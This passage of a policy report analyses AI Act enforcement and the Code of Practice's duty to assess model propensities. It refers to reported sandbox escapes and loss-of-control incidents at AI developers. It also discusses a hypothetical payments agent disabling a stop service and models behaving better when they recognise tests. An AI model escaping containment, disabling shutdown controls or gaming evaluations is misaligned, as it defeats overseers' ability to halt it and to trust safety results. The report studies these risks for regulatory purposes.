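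The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI intended its test to stay in a sandbox, so an accidental escape fits this definition poorly. But it would be odd for a developer to have fewer duties when its containment fails than when it plans a trial on the open internet.

The two positions are easiest to reconcile for a model that the developer later sells. Pre-release research might be exempt while it is under way, but the provider must complete a full risk assessment before release. The Code requires that assessment to take incidents and near misses into account, so a provider that ignored an escape during testing would be putting a model on the market with a defective assessment. The Commission's position is much harder to defend for a model that never leaves the company. Kara would settle the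 question by explicitly extending incident reporting to training, evaluation and internal use.

### What the AI Office can do

The enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The duty to report incidents had already applied for a year, but until then the Commission could not impose a fine for breaking it. The main powers escalate from requests for documents to restrictions and fines:

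| Article | Power | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | The information is needed to check compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access that can include its source code, and appoint independent experts to do so | Earlier information is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
| 93 | Require safety mitigations, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | For mitigations, an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk |
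| 101 | Impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. Refusing a request for information is punishable on its own, as Stan notes. So is giving misleading answers or denying access for an evaluation. When setting a fine, the Commission considers the commitments a provider has made under the Code.

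Article 92 is the most valuable of these powers for assessing propensities. Under Article 91, officials can obtain the provider's test results for the payments agent, but those results depend on which scenarios the provider chose. With access to the model under Article 92, officials could run scenarios that the provider has never seen and that the agent would be less likely to recognise.

Restricting a model's sale is a less targeted measure. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model and is using another. If the tendency came from a training method the company still uses, the replacement could behave the same way. Pandit suggested that regulators clarify which mitigations they can demand, potentially including limits on internet access until a developer has fixed the problem.

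### Staff and expertise

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reported these figures in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, citing a reply from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, to a member of the European Parliament. A month later, Stan's article put the unit at 36 people. The two sources may have counted differently, and Virkkunen's figure is the official one. By either count, the unit is small for the job of checking the safety claims of the world's largest AI developers.

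The scientific panel's 60 independent experts advise the Office on evaluation methods. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The same announcement describes two new channels, a secure one for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on a provider's model. The payments company could use the second channel if it believed the provider had broken the rules.

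### Enforcement so far

The AI Office first used its new powers in its requests for information of 24 August, which included extra Article 55 questions for providers of systemic-risk models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In a speech in October, Virkkunen listed the safety topics as security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

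None of these topics is directly about propensities. A provider could describe a strong sandbox, a list of evaluators and a monitoring system without stating how often its model tries to escape. But external evaluation and monitoring are the two main sources of new evidence about propensities, so the Office should at least learn from the answers where to find that evidence.

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The German news agency dpa-AFX reported the requests on 9 October in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). According to the European Commission, the scientific panel held a special meeting that same day on loss-of-control incidents, how far people can monitor models, and self-improving AI.

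The Future Society and two other organisations want the Commission to go further. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they urged EU leaders to support every step from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU must be able to verify those declarations.

The AI Office may be considering "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk, a term that usually means evaluators working inside a company. It has organised a workshop on the subject. Embedded evaluators could observe a model during development, when the Code requires only lighter checks. The workshop does not commit the AI Office to such a scheme, and the dispute over unreleased models would affect whether it could impose one.

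Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg sources cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources also said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the AI Act's research exemption. If the Commission fined either company on that basis, it could challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which could then rule on whether the Act covers models still in testing.

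## Whether this departs from checking listed attributes

Officials have no formal pass mark to compare the payments agent's Model Report with. This is unusual in EU product law, where a manufacturer normally checks its product against requirements that legislators listed in advance. How a provider should prepare its evidence, and how much legal protection it gets from following the Code, depend on whether the duty to assess propensities breaks with that approach or extends it.

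### How the EU usually checks a product

An electric kettle illustrates the usual procedure:

1. Legislators set broad requirements, for example that the kettle must not give its user an electric shock.
2. European standards bodies turn these into technical detail, such as the voltage that the insulation has to withstand.
3. The manufacturer checks the kettle against the requirements, a step called conformity assessment. For some riskier products, an independent organisation known as a notified body has to take part.
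4. The manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the kettle.
5. National authorities can test kettles on sale and order unsafe ones off the market.

A standard gets special legal status only after a further check. For the AI Act, the European Commission says it will review each finished standard and, if the standard accurately reflects the law, have a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. Manufacturers don't have to follow such a harmonised standard, but those that do get a "presumption of conformity", which means that an authority that thinks their product is unsafe has to show why. Manufacturers that don't follow the standard have to show that their own solution meets the requirements.

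### The same procedure for high-risk AI

The AI Act applies this procedure to high-risk AI systems. A system is a finished application, which may contain a general-purpose model. The European Commission's examples of high-risk uses include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, as well as safety components in transport and robot-assisted surgery.

Articles 8 to 15 list what such a system needs. Article 8 is the general duty to comply, and the others cover:

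- a risk-management system (Article 9);
- suitable training and test data, including checks for bias (Article 10);
- technical documentation and automatic logs (Articles 11 and 12);
- clear instructions for the businesses that use the system (Article 13);
- effective human oversight (Article 14);
- appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).

Article 15 comes closest to a list of attributes in the ordinary sense. For CV-sorting software, accuracy might mean how often it correctly identifies applicants who meet a job's stated requirements. Robustness would include coping with a badly scanned CV, and cybersecurity would include resisting instructions that an applicant hides in white text.

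Article 43 determines who carries out the check. The provider of the CV software does it, by examining its documentation, development process and quality management. Some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, need a notified body unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards. AI in a product that already has its own safety law, such as a medical device, goes through that law's procedure with the AI requirements added. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, confirms that adding AI does not by itself force a manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product's own law lets a manufacturer avoid one by following harmonised standards, the manufacturer must also have followed harmonised standards or equivalent specifications for all the AI requirements to do so.

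None of this is in operation yet. The rules for listed uses such as CV sorting were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the amendment moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The dates moved mainly because the standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so the supposedly unusual procedure will have been running for more than two years before the one it is said to depart from.

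### The lists behind the requirements

The AI Act's high-risk requirements grew out of earlier work on "trustworthy AI". In 2019 the Commission-appointed High-Level Expert Group on AI set out seven requirements in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The Act's preamble refers to these seven requirements. In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a similar list of seven characteristics in its *AI Risk Management Framework*. Both documents are voluntary, and their lists overlap heavily with the Act's high-risk requirements.

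| EU expert group, 2019 | Closest NIST characteristic, 2023 | Main high-risk rule |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | No direct equivalent | Article 14 |
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | Article 15 |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Article 10 |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Article 13 |
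| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Article 10 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No direct equivalent | No direct equivalent |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Articles 11 and 12 |

Neither list contains misalignment, power-seeking or collusion. The expert group came closest when it explained that robust systems reliably behave as intended, which is a large part of alignment with human intent.

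NIST takes its definition of reliability from an international technical specification, which describes it as performing as required "under given conditions". That qualification causes no problem for a kettle, which will heat water as safely in a kitchen as in a laboratory if the voltage and amount of water are the same. But an AI agent that can tell a test from real use might behave differently in each, even if the conditions look the same to the tester.

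### The two regimes side by side

The table compares the high-risk rules with the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

| | High-risk AI systems | Models under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Object assessed | A system with an intended purpose | A model with many possible uses, including versions with few safeguards |
| Who sets the yardstick | Legislators list the requirements, standards bodies add detail, and the provider judges the remaining risk | The provider sets its own risk tiers and acceptance criteria, within the Code's rules |
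| Fixed or open list | Fixed requirements, with an analysis of foreseeable risks inside them | Four fixed risks, an open search for others and a non-exhaustive list of sources |
| Timing | Before sale and after a substantial modification, with monitoring in between | Lighter tests during development, a full assessment before release, then monitoring and updates |
| May the thing assessed mislead the assessor? | The rules address attacks by outsiders, not deception by the system | Tests must minimise the risk of deception by the model |
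| Legal effect | A harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, and a compliant system carries the CE marking | Following the Code helps to demonstrate compliance, with no presumption and no CE marking |

The two regimes can apply to the same product. If a company builds CV-sorting software on a model covered by the Code, the model's provider assesses the model and the software company assesses the finished system. The amended Article 25 requires a written agreement between them about the information and technical access the software company needs. The article does not mention propensities, but the software company could reasonably argue that a known tendency to discriminate is necessary information.

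### The case that the Code is a departure

A list of attributes works well when everyone knows what the product is for. Accuracy has a clear meaning for the CV software because its intended purpose is to sort applications. The model inside the payments agent may also write essays, answer medical questions and run laboratory equipment, so no single accuracy figure describes it. The Code therefore starts from ways the model could cause harm. The model's provider writes scenarios and uses them to decide which tests to run, whereas the CV company starts with the requirements.

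Gil Gasiola (2025), in *The GPAI Code of Practice*, finds a similar difference in how the Act classifies risks. An AI system counts as high-risk largely because its use, such as recruitment, appears on a list. The Act treats general-purpose models as a distinct category, judged by whether they could have a significant impact on the EU market or on society, which a list of uses cannot determine.

The payments provider's search for risks is also open-ended, because it has to look for unexpected behaviour as well as the behaviour it already has in mind. The Code's recital (g) invokes the precautionary principle for risks on which scientific data "does not yet permit a complete assessment". By contrast, once the CV company has shown that its software meets every requirement, its pre-market conformity assessment ends with a declaration of compliance.

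The Code lets providers set their own acceptance criteria, as Gil Gasiola also notes, but this differs less from the high-risk regime than it first appears. Article 15 requires "appropriate" accuracy without giving a figure, and Article 9 leaves the provider of a high-risk system to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In both regimes, a company makes the first judgement about its own product. The high-risk regime gives it less freedom, because the legislature sets the requirements, and standards may later specify how to meet them.

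The Code's rule on deception is a clearer break. Article 15 of the Act covers people who attack an AI system, for example by tampering with its training data. The July amendment likewise lists "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address. The Code also requires evaluators to guard against the model itself, since it may behave differently when it recognises a test.

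EU product law has dealt before with products that perform better when tested. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution properly only during them. EU law already generally prohibited such "defeat devices", and the EU later added emissions tests on public roads. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software on purpose, so investigators could look for it in the car's code and hold people responsible. A model, however, may learn in training to behave better when tested without anyone intending it, and there may be no line of code for investigators to find.

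Finally, the Code lists misalignment as a source of risk. If the payments agent disabled the stop service, an assessor using the high-risk list could record a failure of human oversight. Under the Code, the provider must also consider whether the agent tends to put its task above people's instructions, and where else that tendency might appear.

### The case that it continues the usual approach

The Code defines propensities by behaviour, so a provider can study them by observing what a model does and how often. The provider doesn't have to establish whether the payments agent, for example, wants anything. Engineers already measure tendencies of this kind, such as how many times a brake fails per million kilometres, so the Code may be less unusual than the word "propensity" suggests.

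Several entries on the list also resemble problems that the high-risk requirements already cover. Hallucination is close to a failure of accuracy, unreliability is a failure of the consistency that Article 15 requires, and Article 10 addresses discriminatory bias. Even conflict with other AI systems has a precedent in Article 15, which requires robustness against faults that arise when a system interacts with people or other systems. The July amendment says that the high-risk requirements also address "unpredictable model behaviour".

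Loss of control also has a counterpart in Article 14, which requires high-risk systems to let the people overseeing them intervene or halt the system through a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The ability to shut a system down was therefore a listed attribute before the Code existed. The two regimes differ in how much an assessor must find out about that ability. For ordinary software, pressing the button and seeing whether the system stops is largely enough. With the payments agent, the provider also has to find out whether the agent would disable the button before anyone presses it.

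The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems also require ongoing checks. Article 9 describes risk management as a continuous process that lasts for the system's whole life and covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 72 requires monitoring after sale, and Article 73 requires reports of serious incidents. The Code, in turn, resembles a checklist in some ways. Providers must always assess the same four risks and define measurable risk tiers, although they do not have to include propensities in those tiers.

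The July amendment also weakened the idea that EU rules for AI systems depend only on what a system is for. It added a ban on systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, which has applied since 2 December 2026. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as any system that lacks reasonable safeguards and whose design or training makes such images "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A provider therefore cannot escape the ban just because it intended its image generator for something else. Whether a system is banned depends partly on what it foreseeably does, although this is not the same as a duty to measure propensities.

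Scholars such as Gianmarco Gori, who read the Act as product legislation, could use these points. The Code largely follows the structure of such legislation, since its full assessment and Model Report are both due when a model goes on sale.

The continuity argument is convincing about what providers measure, but less so about what they may conclude from it. Passing a proper test is normally enough to show that a kettle meets the requirement. Under the Code, a good result is only one piece of evidence, and the provider has to ask why the model produced it.

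### Two models with identical scores

Suppose two versions of the payments agent, A and B, have the same scores on every benchmark, and neither disabled the stop service in 1,000 test runs. The Code allows the provider to release A and hold back B, and may require it to. The clearest proof is in Appendix 2.2, under which a model with equal scores does not count as "similarly safe or safer" if a known difference could materially increase the risk.

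Several kinds of evidence could separate the two:

| Evidence | How A and B might differ | Why it counts under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of tests | A recognised 100 of its 1,000 runs as tests, B recognised 900 | The safety margin must cover weaknesses in the assessment |
| Written reasoning | A cited the ban on touching the stop service, B noted that it lacked the password | Evaluators can use reasoning to check what a result means |
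| Training | B's training gave extra rewards for finishing jobs quickly | A known difference could make harmful behaviour more likely |
| Earlier use | Staff caught a trial copy of B trying to disable a control | Near misses feed into the identification of risks |
| Release | Customers can download B and remove its guardrails | The release strategy is a source of risk |

The first row alone could change the decision. If recognised runs are excluded, the 95% upper bound on harmful acts is about 0.33% per run for A and 3% for B. A provider that had set a 1% limit could accept the result for A but not for B.

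The last row concerns affordances, not propensities. B may be no more inclined to cause harm than A, but its provider would be less able to stop it.

A provider can look beyond the scores only within limits. Appendix 2.2 refers to known differences and "reasonable grounds", so a vague suspicion that B is less trustworthy would not be enough to deny it the status. If A and B also matched in their reasoning, training, history and setting, the provider would have no basis for treating them differently. The Code therefore doesn't require providers to guess at differences that the evidence doesn't show, and in this respect it is close to ordinary product testing.

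Two CV-sorting systems with identical results would normally both pass their conformity assessments if their documentation and risk management were also in order. They could still be treated differently afterwards, because Article 82 of the Act lets a national authority demand action on a system that meets every requirement but still presents a risk. Product law, like the Code, therefore allows for the possibility that a compliant product is dangerous. Under product law, this problem falls mainly to authorities after the product is on sale, whereas the Code makes it part of the provider's own decision before release.

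The Code also allows companies to treat identical agents differently, which is harder to defend. Suppose that A and B belong to different companies and match in every respect, including their propensities. One company might accept 0.5 severe payment failures a year and the other only 0.1. If each agent's estimated rate is 0.2 failures a year, before any safety margin, the first company would sell its agent and the second would not. Legislators or standards bodies could remove this inconsistency by setting a common limit, which is one of the main attractions of the traditional approach.

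### What following the Code proves

Some commentators say that a provider that follows the Code enjoys a "presumption of compliance". This is wrong, although the mistake is understandable.

Article 53(4) of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, and Article 55(2) covers those with systemic risk. Both allow a provider to rely on a code of practice to "demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is published. The next sentence of each provision grants a presumption of conformity only for compliance with harmonised standards, so the omission of codes appears deliberate.

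Objective A of the Code describes it as a guiding document for demonstrating compliance, but says that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. That wording alone doesn't rule out a presumption of conformity, because a presumption that an authority can rebut isn't conclusive either. Recital 41 of the European Union's July amending regulation is more explicit. It states that codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The recital cites Article 54(2) but must mean Article 55(2), since Article 54 is about the representatives that non-EU providers appoint. The error doesn't affect the meaning.

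The amendment also removed the Commission's power under Article 56(6) to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision that would have given the code "general validity" across the EU. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, taking utmost account of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes its assessment. A finding that the Code is adequate does not show whether a particular provider has followed it properly or whether the payments agent is safe.

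Part of the confusion may come from a presumption in the Code itself. Measure 8.1, on who is responsible for systemic risk inside a company, is "presumed to be fulfilled" if the company adopts a certain structure. This includes a board-level committee that oversees the risk and an executive who monitors it without also running research or product development. The presumption covers only whether a signatory has met that measure and does not extend to the AI Act.

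The drafters put their only such presumption in a measure on company organisation, where an official can easily check whether a committee exists. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. The Code has no equivalent presumption for propensities, and a provider could complete every listed test and still miss the tendency that matters.

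If the payments provider had met a harmonised standard covering its risk assessment, the assessment would be presumed compliant, and in a dispute the AI Office would have to show why it was still inadequate. Following the Code creates no such presumption. A provider can offer its adherence as evidence, and officials can weigh it against everything else they know. The Commission's promise to focus its enforcement on adherence narrows this gap in practice, but that policy would be much easier to change than the Act.

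### Progress towards a standard for models

The Act does allow general-purpose models to use the usual system, in which a model that meets harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the obligations those standards cover. The second paragraph of *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* requires the Commission to request standards "without undue delay" for all the high-risk requirements and, "as applicable", for the duties on models.

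According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission had still not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose AI models in October 2026, and instead presented the Code as a practical tool comparable to such a standard. The July amendment obliges the Commission to request further standards to help companies comply with the high-risk rules and existing product laws together, but this duty does not cover these models.

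Models that meet "common specifications", technical rules that the Commission adopts itself, would also benefit from a presumption of conformity, according to the European Commission's *Article 41* page. As with harmonised standards, the Commission must first request a standard. It can adopt common specifications only if the standards bodies then refuse the request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate.

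Work on high-risk systems suggests that a standard for models would take years. The Commission first asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on those systems in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and a revised one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, appeared in October 2026, while the others were still in development. If the Commission requested a standard for models in January 2027 and it took as long as this first one, it would arrive in mid-2030.

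A standard for propensities would also be harder to keep reliable than a standard for kettles, whose tests can be public and stay the same for decades. If a propensity standard contained a fixed set of scenarios for testing whether agents disable stop services, providers could train their models on the scenarios, and later models might recognise them. Scores would then improve whether or not the agents became safer.

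Standards bodies could avoid this by specifying how to test instead of what score to reach. A standard might set out how many scenarios a provider needs, how closely they should resemble real use, and how to report runs in which the model recognised the test. The provider would keep the scenarios secret or replace them regularly. Such a standard would resemble the one on quality management, which also concerns how an organisation works. It could give the payments provider a presumption that it had tested its agent properly, but someone would still have to decide how many disabled stop services to accept.
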